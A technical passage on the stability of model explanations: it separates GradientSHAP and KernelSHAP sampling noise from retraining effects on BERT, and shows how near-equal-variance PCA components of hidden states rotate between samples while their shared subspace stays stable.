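GradientSHAP can give different scores for the same model and text because it draws its references and points at random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this variation from differences between retrained models. A researcher can measure the sampling variance by running GradientSHAP many times on one model, then explain several retrained models and subtract that variance to measure the effect of retraining.

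Suppose a token's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across retrained models, each explained once, and 0.4 across repeated runs on a single model. If the two sources are independent, the standard deviation due to retraining is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.4^2} = 0.3$$

Most of the variance is therefore sampling error, which more samples would reduce. Fixing the random seed would make repeated runs identical, but each run would still contain the same error.

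A fixed seed may also have affected the results for KernelSHAP. In their follow-up, Zafar and colleagues ran KernelSHAP ten times on the same BERT model and IMDb reviews. The overlap between runs was typically 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Since no overlap can exceed 100%, the token overlap must have been 38% or less in at least half of the reviews. Yet the first study reported a token overlap of 68% between two differently trained BERT models on IMDb. Explanations should not agree more between two models than between two runs on one model, so the first study probably used the same random draws for both models.

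Scoring sentences directly gave more stable results across runs in all 12 settings, but adding up token scores within each sentence often made stability worse. The gain therefore came from having fewer units to score. A review with ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, and KernelSHAP could draw more than 2,000 samples. A review with 230 words has far too many subsets of words for any sample to cover.

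### Principal components that rotate

PCA uses no random draws, but its components depend on which texts the researcher collected. If two components have nearly equal variance, a small accidental correlation in the sample can rotate them.

Suppose each hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 1.1 and 1.0. In a sample of 100 reviews, their measured covariance $c$ will typically be about 0.1 above or below zero. The angle $\theta$ between the first component and the first number's axis is given by

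$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{s_1 - s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the measured variances. If these are exactly 1.1 and 1.0, a covariance of 0.1 rotates the component by 32°, and a covariance of −0.1 rotates it by 32° the other way. The table compares this with a case in which the variances are far apart:

| Variances | Covariance in the two samples | First component, sample 1 | First component, sample 2 | Cosine similarity |
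|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.1 and −0.1 | (0.85, 0.53) | (0.85, −0.53) | 0.45 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.3 and −0.3 | (1.00, 0.03) | (1.00, −0.03) | 0.998 |

In the first case, a researcher could name the first component differently in each sample, even though the classifier and the kind of text are the same. The measured variances also fluctuate by about 0.15, which is more than the gap between them, so the two components can swap order. With 10,000 reviews, the typical covariance falls to 0.01 and the rotation to about 6°.

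The plane that contains both components is much more stable. Let $v_1, \dots, v_q$ be the first $q$ components in one sample and $w_1, \dots, w_q$ those in the other. The overlap between the two subspaces is

$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}(v_j \cdot w_k)^2$$

The overlap is 1 if both sets of components span the same subspace, and it averages $q/768$ for random subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. In the first case, the squared cosines are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, so the overlap is $2/2 = 1$. Two components always span the same plane when the data has only two dimensions, but adding a third dimension with a variance of 0.1 would tilt the plane by only a few degrees, and the overlap would stay above 0.99.

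A subspace is stable only if there is a clear gap in variance after its last component. With variances of 10, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.1, it makes sense to compare the first component alone or the first three together, but not the first two, because that would separate the second and third components, whose variances are nearly equal. Researchers can check stability by repeating the PCA on many random samples of their texts.

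Two networks trained from scratch can store the same information in different dimensions, so even their PCA subspaces may look unrelated. Researchers can still compare the networks by running both on the same texts and testing whether one network's component scores predict the other's.
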